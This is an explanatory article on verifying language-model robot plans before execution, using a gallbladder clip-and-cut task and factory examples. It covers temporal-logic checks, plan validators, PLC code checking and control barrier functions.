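# Checking a language model's decisions before a surgical or industrial robot acts on them

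## How a language model comes to move a robot

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate text piece by piece. Since 2022, robotics researchers have used language models to turn ordinary instructions into something a robot can carry out, and some of these robots can injure people. In *SRT-H* (2025), Kim, Chen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had a language-based planner direct a surgical robot through part of a gallbladder removal. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders they tried, working on tissue removed from the body. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described humanoid robots sorting metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, with one Google DeepMind model tracking the job and another moving the arms and hands.

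Other software or a person can check, restrict or refuse the output of such a model before it reaches a motor. Engineers verify a system or plan by showing that it meets its specification, the written, machine-readable rules it must obey. They validate a system by showing that it does what its users and patients need in real use. A plan can pass verification and still hurt someone if the specification left something out.

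### The operation used as an example

Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). The gallbladder stores bile and empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. A small artery runs beside the cystic duct. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to close the cystic duct and this artery, usually with metal clips, and then cut them.

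Hansen and colleagues recorded over 18,000 demonstrations of this phase on pig tissue to train SRT-H, and split the phase into 17 tasks. One instrument grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls. The other, a clip applier, sets a clip at the bottom of the first tube, goes back for a new clip, sets it close to the first, and sets a third at the top. Scissors then replace the clip applier and cut the tube, and the sequence starts again on the second tube.

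Suppose a planner assists in this operation under one rule: it may cut the cystic duct only after clips are in place on both sides of where it will cut. Logicians can also write this rule as a formula. Poor closure of the duct or the artery can cause a bile leak or bleeding. *Clipless Versus Clip-Based Cystic Duct Closure in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* estimates that bile leaks follow 0.3 to 1% of these operations, even with human surgeons.

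### From the instruction to the motor

When a surgeon says, "Clip and divide the cystic duct," the first component to act is the planner, a language model that turns the instruction and a view of the scene into a sequence of robot actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of ways to do this. At one end, the model picks one skill at a time from a fixed menu. SayCan (2022) scores each skill's description against the instruction, weights the score by a learned estimate of whether the skill can succeed from the current state, and runs the highest-scoring skill. At the other end, the model writes a program. In Code as Policies (2023), it writes Python that queries the cameras, does the geometry and calls the robot's control routines. The program can contain loops ("if the clip did not close, fetch another"), and an engineer can read it before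 the robot moves. Programs also tend to work better on long tasks. With unfamiliar instructions, they succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that only chose steps in words.

Neither output moves a motor by itself. The software must first use camera images to convert "Place a clip at the base of the duct" into a target position and angle for the tip of the tool. A motion planner then searches for a path that takes the arm there without hitting any obstacle in its model of the scene. A controller follows the path, comparing the measured joint positions with the intended ones many times a second and sending corrections to the actuators, the motors or drives that move the robot or its tool. The controller works only with joint angles and a jaw opening, which don't distinguish a bile duct from a length of thread.

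A vision-language-action model, or VLA, replaces most of this chain with a single model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Its usual parts, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), are a visual encoder that turns the images into numerical features, a language model that combines these with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the motion commands. Formally, the model is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$ over the next action $a_t$, given the observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the actions of human demonstrators more probable. Many VLAs output a sequence of future actions from one observation, which makes the motion smoother but means that the robot responds to new observations less often.

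An end-to-end model's decisions are hard to check because it produces no written plan between the instruction and the movement. After a failure, a reviewer can read the transcript of a step-by-step planner's choices or the logic of a program, but nobody can read an end-to-end model's weights in that way.

Builders often combine the two designs. In SRT-H, the upper model looks at the surgical scene and issues a task instruction, a corrective instruction (for example, "move the right gripper away from me") and a flag that determines which of the two the lower model follows. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 likewise plans the steps and leaves motor control to a VLA (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). In such systems, a check can examine the sentence passed between the two models, but the lower model's interpretation of it is visible only in the robot's motion.

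### Why a wrong plan differs from a wrong answer

The machinery standard ISO 12100 describes how injury occurs in three stages, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts to robots that take spoken commands. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a blade or a heavy moving arm. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard. Harm is the injury or damage that may follow. A factory can often prevent hazardous situations by keeping people away from the machine, but a surgical team cannot, because operating requires bringing a blade to the patient.

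A filter can remove a wrong answer from a screen before anybody acts on it, but it cannot reattach a duct that a robot has cut. Li and colleagues also note that in situations that unfold within milliseconds, a correct intervention has no effect if it arrives late. Small error rates also add up over a procedure. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole phase would succeed only about 84% of the time. Real runs do better than this where the robot can recover from its mistakes. Videos on the project page of *SRT-H* (2025) show the language model correcting a missed grasp and a clip applier that had overshot its target. Those mistakes left time for a second attempt, which a wrong cut would not.

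A safe state is the condition a robot should enter when something fails. In surgery, stopping is sometimes the wrong response. When Hansen and colleagues recorded their demonstrations, the operator released the pull on the gallbladder between clips to prevent tissue damage. An arm that froze in the middle of a pull would keep the tissue under tension, so the safe state there may be to let go gently. If the scissors are half closed around a duct, it may be to open them.

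### Where a check can stand

A gate is a check that a proposed action must pass before the robot executes it. The earliest a gate can run is before the planner, when there are no robot steps to examine yet. SafeGate, by Obi and colleagues, does this by having a language model list the hazards in a command, using a description of the scene and of the person served. Fixed rules then authorize the command, reject it, or defer to a human. They reject when a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and defer when critical information is missing or when a hazard matches none of the prepared templates. The rules cannot catch a hazard that the language model leaves off the list.

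A second gate can examine the finished plan, where the order of steps and their preconditions are visible. *SafeInferCom* (2026) passes candidate plans to a standard plan validator and states that the resulting guarantee holds only relative to the supplied description of the task. The guarantee does not cover errors in linking words to things, omissions from the description, or failures of perception or execution. In the gallbladder case, the validator can confirm that the clips precede the cut, but it treats "cystic duct" only as a name and cannot check that the robot has applied it to the right structure. Checking only the syntax establishes even less. Li and colleagues cite a system whose generated planning problems had correct syntax at least 99% of the time, yet in its hardest domain only 58% yielded a plan that a validator accepted.

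Further down, a gate between the motion planner and the controller can check the path for speed, reach and forbidden regions, but it has no information about why the arm is going there. When a vision-language-action (VLA) model drives the robot directly from the instruction, this is the first point after the model where there is anything to check.

Once the arm is moving, a run-time monitor watches execution and stops or alters it when the robot is about to break a rule. The monitor can use measured positions, forces and live images, so it is the only automatic check with access to what is happening. Interpreting the images is hard, though. Gemini Robotics ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time when asked to place video frames in one of five stages of task progress. Hansen and Xu report that it located key moments with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That was an improvement on earlier models,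 but scissors can close in less than 0.96 seconds.

A person can be involved at any of these points, by approving the plan, watching the motion or pressing stop. Unlike any gate, the surgeon understands what the operation is for, but the surgeon's attention and reaction time are limited.

None of these checks can substitute for another. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) stress that a formally verified plan does not guarantee safe contact with the object. They also distinguish three strengths of evidence. A proof holds within an explicit model, a statistical bound limits the probability of failure under stated assumptions, and an observed result covers the situations tested.

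### Levels of surgical autonomy

A separate scale, from 0 to 5, describes how much the person still does. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a proposal by Yang and co-workers. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that a related technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. The definitions below follow *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which found that most cleared robots were at level 1.

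| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing; there is no robotic equipment | Everything |
| 1, robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's hands, perhaps filtering tremor or resisting some motions | Controls every movement continuously |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for a specific task | Chooses the task and supplies the information it needs |
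| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient, then executes the approved one | Selects or revises the plan |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, executes it and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan, supervises, may intervene |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and completes the whole procedure without prior approval | May intervene, but the robot does not depend on it |

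A planner that offered the surgeon several clipping strategies and carried out the chosen one would be at level 3, and one that chose a strategy itself and asked only for approval would be at level 4. Authors do not apply the scale uniformly. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone to an approved plan at level 3, whereas *Surgery 4.0* puts the same kind of action at level 4. The level does not measure risk, which depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues note. At both levels, the surgeon approves a plan, such as "cut the cystic duct", before seeing which tube the robot will cut.

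### How the clip-and-cut task can fail

Steps in the wrong order are the easiest failure to catch. If the planner proposes the cut after the second clip, before any clip is on the gallbladder side, a validator can find the violation in the plan.

The planner may instead plan the steps in the right order but on the wrong duct. The clip rule would not catch this error, because every step satisfies it. Surgeons make the same mistake when they take the common bile duct for the cystic duct, then clip and divide it. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) puts major bile duct injury at roughly 0.15 to 0.36% of operations, and cites an analysis of 252 injuries that found a visual illusion to be the primary cause in 97%. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury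 during cholecystectomy* associates bile duct injury with up to a threefold increase in mortality.

Surgeons instead use the "critical view of safety", in which they clear away tissue until they can confirm that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* reports that they cannot obtain this view in around 10% of cases. SRT-H has little training data on such difficult cases because Hansen and colleagues excluded about a tenth of their specimens for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct.

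An ambiguous instruction can cause the same damage. In those recordings, the left tube is typically the cystic duct, so a planner that guesses what "cut the left tube" means will usually be right. When the left tube is another structure, the guess could lead the robot to cut the wrong one. A gate that defers and asks the surgeon which structure they mean adds a few seconds.

A robot can also execute a correct plan badly. *Endoscopic Management of Benign Pancreaticobiliary Disorders* lists misplaced or displaced clips among the causes of leaks from the stump of the duct. In one of the *SRT-H* videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the language model corrects it. If it had closed, a log of completed steps could still have recorded a clip in place, and the cut would have followed with the rule apparently satisfied.

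In a factory, the information missing from a plan is more often about a person. Suppose a planner correctly directs an arm to carry metal housings from a rack to a bench, but halfway through, a worker leans across the path to pick up a dropped tool. A gate that checks the plan could not have caught this, because she was not there when the planner made it. Only a monitor or a colleague with a stop button can protect her. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that detects people nearby and brings the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google combines this with conventional physical safety measures, which is sensible because the same model also plans the task, so a single misreading of the scene could cause both a bad plan and a failure to stop. Success rates do not show that a robot is safe around people either.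 According to 凤凰网, the Mercedes-Benz trial reached 96% over a number of attempts that DeepMind did not disclose, but that figure counts sorted parts and does not measure how close the arms came to anyone.

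## Proving that a plan obeys written safety rules

A formal check takes a plan, a description of what each action does and a written rule, and calculates whether the plan breaks the rule. It does not require moving the robot or having someone judge whether the plan looks sensible. For the clip rule, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Describing the operation

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Describing work on the cystic duct takes very few preconditions or effects. In the table below, the "bile-duct side" is the end of the duct that stays in the patient.

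| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load a clip | The robot holds an empty clip applier | The applier is full |
| Clip the bile-duct side | The applier is full | A clip is on the bile-duct side; the applier is empty |
| Clip the gallbladder side | The applier is full | A clip is on the gallbladder side; the applier is empty |
| Change to scissors | The robot holds an empty clip applier | The robot holds scissors |
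| Cut the duct | The robot holds scissors | The duct is in two pieces |

The checker starts from the initial state and applies the effects of each action in turn. The resulting sequence of states is the plan's trace. In *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a plan $[a_1, \ldots, a_T]$ with trace $(s_0, \ldots, s_T)$ is executable if every state $s_{i-1}$ satisfies the preconditions of the next action, $a_i$. The plan reaches its goal if the last state satisfies the goal, and it is safe if the whole trace satisfies the safety constraints.

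Engineers usually write such descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Its third version, PDDL3, added constraints on the whole trace. Most of the robot studies below check plans with VAL, a standard PDDL plan validator.

### The clip rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$). $G\,a$ means that $a$ holds in every state from now on, $F\,a$ means that $a$ holds in some state, now or later, and $X\,a$ means that $a$ holds in the next state. $a\,U\,b$ means that $b$ eventually becomes true and $a$ holds until then. LTL describes infinite sequences of states, so one can extend a finite plan by repeating its last state forever.

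Let $b$ stand for "a clip is on the bile-duct side", $g$ for "a clip is on the gallbladder side" and $c$ for "the duct is in two pieces". The rule "no cut until both clips are placed" becomes

$$\neg c \; U \; (b \wedge g).$$

This formula is false if the surgeon abandons the operation before clipping anything, because $U$ requires the clips to go on eventually, which is easy to miss in the English sentence. A rule for surgery has to allow people to stop, so a better version is $(\neg c \; U \; (b \wedge g)) \vee G\,\neg c$, which means that either the clips go on before the cut or the cut never happens.

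PDDL3 can express this kind of ordering with `sometime-before`. The constraint `(sometime-before (cut duct) (clipped duct gallbladder-side))` requires a clip on the gallbladder side at some point before the cut, and a second constraint requires one on the other side.

### Two plans, step by step

Plan A below follows the usual order of three clips and a cut. Plan B leaves out the third clip.

| Step | Plan A | True afterwards | Plan B | True afterwards |
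|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load a clip | – | Load a clip | – |
| 2 | Clip the bile-duct side | $b$ | Clip the bile-duct side | $b$ |
| 3 | Load a clip | $b$ | Load a clip | $b$ |
| 4 | Clip the bile-duct side again | $b$ | Clip the bile-duct side again | $b$ |
| 5 | Load a clip | $b$ | Change to scissors | $b$ |
| 6 | Clip the gallbladder side | $b, g$ | Cut the duct | $b, c$ |
| 7 | Change to scissors | $b, g$ | | |
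| 8 | Cut the duct | $b, g, c$ | | |

The verifier in *SLoSa* checks, in this order, whether it can read the plan, whether the preconditions hold, whether the plan obeys the safety constraints and whether it reaches the goal. The first failure decides the verdict. Plan A passes all four tests. Both $b$ and $g$ hold after step 6, and $c$ is false in every state up to then.

Plan B passes the first two tests because cutting requires only that the robot hold scissors. It fails the third at step 6, where $c$ is true but $g$ has never been true. The verifier labels the plan a safety violation and does not check the goal, which the plan would have met because the duct is cut. Plan B contains two clips, so if an engineer had read "both clips" as "two clips", the resulting rule would have accepted the plan, and bile could then spill from the open gallbladder side.

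The engineer could instead make $b$ and $g$ preconditions of the cut, which is stricter. The $U$ formula no longer restricts the plan once both clips are on, so if the description included an action for removing a clip, a plan could place both, remove one to reposition it, and cut. The precondition would block that plan because it requires both clips to be on at the moment of cutting.

### A correct proof about the wrong duct

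Suppose the vision software labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct. The planner still produces Plan A with the same trace, so the formula holds even though the robot clips and divides the wrong duct. The proof is still valid because it applies to whatever object carries the label.

A further rule could forbid clipping until the critical view of safety has been confirmed. If $v$ means "the view is confirmed", the rule is $\neg (b \vee g) \; U \; v$. It is useful because it requires a check of the anatomy before an irreversible step. But a surgeon or an image classifier has to supply the value of $v$, and the proof still succeeds if that value is wrong.

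The effects in the table are also assumptions, so the checker records $b$ as true even if the real clip has missed the duct. Xu and colleagues measured how often accepted plans fail physically in a much easier task, stacking blocks with a small desktop arm. They ran 30 trials with each of two planners and let the arm execute only the plans the verifier accepted. Nine of the 36 accepted plans failed because the arm placed a block badly or could not reach the top of the stack.

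### Checking every run of a program

A program with loops and branches has many possible traces, unlike a fixed plan, which has only one. For example, a generated program might try up to three times to close a clip on the gallbladder side and then change to scissors. If the program doesn't handle a third failure, it cuts anyway, and validating only the expected sequence would miss this error.

A model checker searches all the runs that the description allows. It relies on the fact that every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses the same result to build controllers. The model checker builds the automaton for the opposite of the rule, steps it alongside the program, and looks for a run that both permit.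 In the example, it would return the run with three failed clips. If the search covers everything and finds no such run, the rule holds for every run of the model. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so searches often run out of time.

Other rules involve quantities, which call for a constraint solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic and searches for values that make it true. To prove that a plan obeys a rule, an engineer gives the solver the plan together with the opposite of the rule. Suppose the clips should sit 4 mm and 10 mm along the duct and the cut at 7 mm, each with an error of up to 1 mm, and the rule requires at least 1 mm between the cut and either clip. The solver finds no values that break the rule, since the worst case leaves exactly 1 mm. With errors of up to 1.5 mm, it would return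 a case that breaks the rule, such as one in which the scissors land on a clip. SafeGate uses an SMT solver in this way to check conditions on a robot's task before execution. Proofs about continuous motion need other methods.

### Validators that guide or train the planner

*SafeInferCom* checks plans while a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before its answer, is still working. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it, has it write down its current plan on a side branch, and passes that plan to the validator VAL. If the plan is valid, the process ends at once. If it is executable but incomplete, the model carries on. If it contains an error, the system inserts the failing step and the reason into the model's text. After three identical errors in a row, the system asks the model for a new approach.

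The experiments used DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes on 500 problems from five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and moving parcels. The table gives the percentage of problems that ended in a valid plan.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no validator | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Up to three rounds, validator checks finished plans | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
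| *SafeInferCom* | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Both together | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

For the middle model, ordinary retries did better than stepping in early. In their reasoning, the models revised faulty intermediate plans less than 37% of the time on average. In a lift-scheduling domain, 84.4% of the largest model's failures came after it had written a valid plan and then abandoned it.

These figures are weak evidence about injury, because an "unsafe" plan in these problems is mostly one with a broken precondition, such as lifting a block that has another on top. Fast Downward, a conventional planner with no language model, solved all 500 problems. The argument for using a language model therefore depends on tasks that have a validator but no ready-made planner. In VirtualHome, a household simulator that fits this description, *SafeInferCom* raised the largest model's success rate from 34% to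 52%, and to 61% with retries. That model averaged 130 seconds per planning problem, which is a long time for a surgical robot to hold tissue under tension.

Two related projects use the validator to train language models. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) added rules to problems in four domains, for example that no block may ever rest on a fragile one. A conventional planner solved the problems, and the team kept only the solutions that VAL accepted. They first trained their models to imitate these solutions. In a second stage, a model wrote several plans for the same problem, VAL classified them by type of error, and training made the better ones more probable. Failed plans received partial credit for how far they got before the first error.

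On 50 test problems per domain, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from at most 2% valid plans to an average of 95.5%, and 0.5% of its plans broke a safety rule. Fan and colleagues also gave it the same problems in ordinary English, which is closer than PDDL to a surgeon's spoken instructions. Success fell to 84.0%, and rule violations rose to 4.0%.

SLoSa improves the training data. A model can score well on a rule without using it if the obvious plan already complies. Xu and colleagues therefore kept a problem only if the added rule made the original plan invalid but left another plan possible. They compared three training sets for a 4-billion-parameter model. When the training problems had no rules, 80% of the model's plans that reached the goal broke a rule. This fell to 5.4% when half the rules in the training set made no difference, and to 0.8% when every rule invalidated the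 original plan.

After both stages of training, SLoSa's three small models produced valid plans for 70.5 to 76.0% of 200 test problems, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which had special training. The comparison probably overstates the small models' advantage, because every model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. In *SafeGen-LLM*, the older GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems in a set chosen to be hard for conventional planners, taking about 102 seconds per problem. Most of the large models' errors in *SLoSa* were broken preconditions, and at most 0.5% of their plans broke the safety rules.

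Training of this kind makes valid plans more frequent, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is valid. That guarantee comes from running the validator on every plan and rejecting those that fail. Training also reduces the number of retries. In *SLoSa*, with up to three rounds of repair, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without this training reached 0.5% success, while the fully trained version reached 77.5% in an average of 1.5 rounds.

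### Programs for factory controllers

Factories have used formal checks on control software for longer. A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its sensors and computes its outputs in a cycle, called a scan, that repeats for as long as the machine runs. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has used its model-checking tool PLCverif in production since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). Engineers fill in requirement patterns, and the tool passes the program to one of several model checkers. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) applies SMT-based checking to ladder diagrams, a graphical language for PLCs.

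Language models now write such programs too, and early results with formal feedback were encouraging. LLM4PLC (2024) returned errors from a compiler and a model checker to the language model, and Li and colleagues report that this raised successful generation from 47% to 72%. The most recent test, *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It connected generated programs to a simulated plant and tracked what happened to the workpieces, using 100 tasks that cover 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. GPT-5.5 on its own succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases and 24.51% of hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment.

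Kim and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 four published workflows that generate and check code, adapted to the benchmark. None improved results consistently. For Agents4PLC, which model-checks the generated code, verification finished successfully on 11 of 100 programs and ran out of time on 69. The 11 verified programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without a safety violation. The 69 that timed out succeeded in 148 of 354 cases and violated a safety constraint in 85. The proofs may not explain this difference, because simple programs are easier both to verify and to get right, and they warn that the groups contain different tasks. LLM4PLC got formal acceptance for only one program, and the model checker had examined a model of the plan that the language model wrote, not the final code.

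One Agents4PLC program passed its formal checks but failed under every condition. It was meant to release a part from a gripper onto a receiver, where a sensor signals that the part has arrived. The program waited for that signal before opening the gripper, so the part could never arrive. The language model had also written the properties to check, and they contained the same misreading of the sensor. This case resembles the mislabelled duct, except that here the specification itself was wrong.

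A poorly chosen property can fail in other ways. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark of ladder-diagram programs in which the obvious rule for a valve would have passed sabotaged programs that never finish running, presumably because a program that hangs never reaches the forbidden state. Catching these programs would require a second property, that every scan finishes.

Where proofs time out, engineers use tests instead, which cover only the runs they try. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) compares programs with the required behaviour scan by scan on 301 tasks. Generating several candidates, repairing compiler errors and selecting with self-written tests raised the pass rate from 74.63% to 83.31%. Checking only every fifth scan missed 21.66% of 157 failures. Some of these were brief, but a gripper that opens for even one scan can drop a housing.

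### Who writes the rules

A surgeon can explain when a duct is safe to cut, and a line supervisor knows which guard must close first, but few surgeons or supervisors know temporal logic, so a specialist has to turn their rules into formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, note that such specialists are scarce and expensive, so organisations either skip formal analysis or apply it to only a few requirements.

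Language models are obvious candidates for translating written rules into logical formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand, and concluded that the models are becoming useful assistants in a partly automated process. Bayat and colleagues ran a larger, harder test with 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Given a few examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula 68.98% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 66.75% of the time. Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex. Software generated the test formulas at random, with up to nine layers of nested time operators, so real safety rules should generally be easier to translate. The test sentences also caused some errors. Reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised average scores by roughly ten percentage points.

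Wrong formulas are hard to notice because they look like right ones. Li and colleagues report that in a test called Planetarium, 94.4% of the planning problems that the older GPT-4o wrote from English descriptions had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the description. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which examines requirements from two aerospace systems, calls such cases "silent failures". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a checker relying on a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan. Nobody has yet found a way to prove that the translation from English into formulas is correct.

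Software can catch some of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) rejects formulas that no trace can satisfy and formulas that every trace satisfies, since neither can express a real requirement. *FCP* (2026) has language models attach a verbatim quotation to each requirement they formalize, and ordinary code verifies the quotations. *FCP* also flags rules whose trigger can never occur. Such a tool would catch a clip rule that applied only to an instrument the robot does not have. For some requirements, *FCP* returns a question instead of a verdict.

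It would not detect the difference between two clips and one clip on each side. Both formulas are meaningful and fit the sentence. *VeriTrans* (2026) argues that choosing between such readings takes knowledge of the field or human judgment. RoboGuard, a safety filter for robots run by language models, leaves that choice to a second, trusted model, which translates its rules for each scene.

In Bayat and colleagues' system, fixed grammatical templates turn the formula back into English, and the user must confirm the result before the software builds a controller. This works well for catching mistakes in logic, such as "always" in place of "eventually". For the clip rule, however, the translation might read "the duct is not cut until both clips are placed", which is the sentence the surgeon started with. It would be better to show the surgeon Plan B, marked as acceptable, because a surgeon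 can object to two clips on one side and none on the other without having to read logic.

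## Proven limits on motion and safe stopping

A program simpler than the language model can sit between the model and the robot's motors and enforce limits on position, speed and force. If the model commands a movement that would break a limit, this program slows, redirects or stops the arm. It relies on measured positions and a map of what to avoid, so it works whether or not the model's plan makes sense.

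### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a software-defined boundary that the robot enforces through its motors. According to *SlicerROS2* (2025), surgical robots often use virtual fixtures to keep the surgeon out of forbidden regions, such as critical anatomy. Someone must first mark that anatomy on a scan and then align the scan with the patient, which is called registration.

One research robot uses them at the base of the skull, where the eye orbits, ear canals and major arteries and nerves lie close together, as Carnegie Mellon University (2013) describes. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, and the robot converts the force of the surgeon's hand into a velocity. Flat planes, which the surgeon sets before the operation, enclose the safe volume. The tool moves freely in the middle, meets growing resistance within a distance $D$ of a plane, and should stop at the plane itself.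 An early version also resisted movements away from the plane, so its designers changed the rule to remove only the part of the velocity that points at the plane:

$$v' = v - \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)(v \cdot n)\,n.$$

Here $v$ is the requested velocity, $d$ is the distance to the plane and $n$ is the direction straight away from it.

Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, used theorem provers to test whether a tool that starts inside the safe volume always stays there. They proved that it does when the volume is bounded by a single plane and the robot reacts instantly. The real robot could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react, so a fast tool could cross the zone where the robot resists its motion between two readings. A tool moving at about 110 mm/s would cross a 2 mm zone in that time.

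The designers solved this by having the controller predict the tool's path over the next cycle, but the prover then found a counterexample where two planes meet at an acute angle. Suppose a floor and a sloping roof meet at 60°, with the tool tip in the corner. The surgeon pushes down at 10 mm/s and further into the corner at 3 mm/s. The controller removes the downward motion, leaving 3 mm/s into the corner, part of which points into the roof. When it removes that part too, the tool moves down through the floor at 1.3 mm/s. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but did not know its practical effect. They had tested the robot on a cadaver using the earlier rule.

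The redesigned controller multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1, so a correction for one plane cannot create motion towards another. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved it safe for any number of planes at any angles. The proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes. The proof covers the algorithm with flat boundaries and a simplified force response, but not the software that implements the algorithm on the robot.

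### A speed limit that tightens near an artery

Control barrier functions apply the same idea to boundaries of almost any shape. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set as all states $x$ where some function $h(x)$ is at least zero. The controller must then always satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The system may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Under mild conditions, a system that starts in the safe set and obeys this inequality never leaves it.

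Suppose a tool tip must stay at least 2 mm from an artery. If $d$ is the distance in millimetres, then $h = d - 2$. With a gain of 2 per second, $\alpha(h) = 2h$. The tip approaches at speed $v$, so $\dot h = -v$, and the inequality becomes

$$v \le 2(d - 2).$$

| Distance to the artery | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|
| 6 mm | 8 mm/s |
| 4 mm | 4 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 2 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 0 |
| 1.5 mm | The tip must retreat at 1 mm/s or more |

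A tip that starts 6 mm away and always moves at the limit follows $d(t) = 2 + 4e^{-2t}$. It is 2.54 mm away after one second and 2.07 mm after two, and it never reaches 2 mm.

A filter replaces the requested velocity with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. If the planner requests 8 mm/s towards the artery and 5 mm/s along it from 3 mm away, the filter reduces the speed towards the artery to 2 mm/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. A higher gain permits faster work near the artery but requires harder braking. An arm 6 mm from the artery, approaching at the maximum permitted speed, must initially decelerate at 16 mm/s² with a gain of 2 and at 400 mm/s² with a gain of 10. The guarantee fails if the motors cannot brake this hard.

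Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, prefer barriers over virtual fixtures because fixtures typically lack formal guarantees and have abrupt boundaries that can cause unintended movements. The skull-base controller is an exception in that it has formal guarantees. In simulation, they set a minimum distance from the centre of each of several neighbouring tumours, and the robot cut out one tumour intact without cutting into the next. Their method needs no detailed model of the robot's mechanics, but the velocity controller must correct errors at a rate higher than the barrier's gain, here 2 per second.

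### Why the language model cannot be the brake

Without a barrier, the language model would have to decide when to stop. If each call takes two seconds, a tip moving at 8 mm/s travels 16 mm before the answer arrives. Starting 6 mm from the artery, the tip would touch it after 0.75 seconds. Even if the model correctly answered "stop", the tip would already be 10 mm past the point of contact.

Moving more slowly would help a little. Even with instant braking, the arm could not exceed 2 mm/s if it must travel no more than 4 mm in two seconds. The skull-base robot would move only 0.15 mm during its 18.2-millisecond delay at 8 mm/s.

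A brake needs a guaranteed maximum response time, so a faster model would not be enough. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the usual software and graphics processors for neural networks are designed for good average speed, and that individual response times vary considerably.

### A barrier on a vision-language-action model

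*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier to an existing VLA without retraining it. A second model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. Detection software finds it in the camera images, and depth measurements give its position. The system then encloses the object and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids and filters each motion command to keep the ellipsoids apart. This filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

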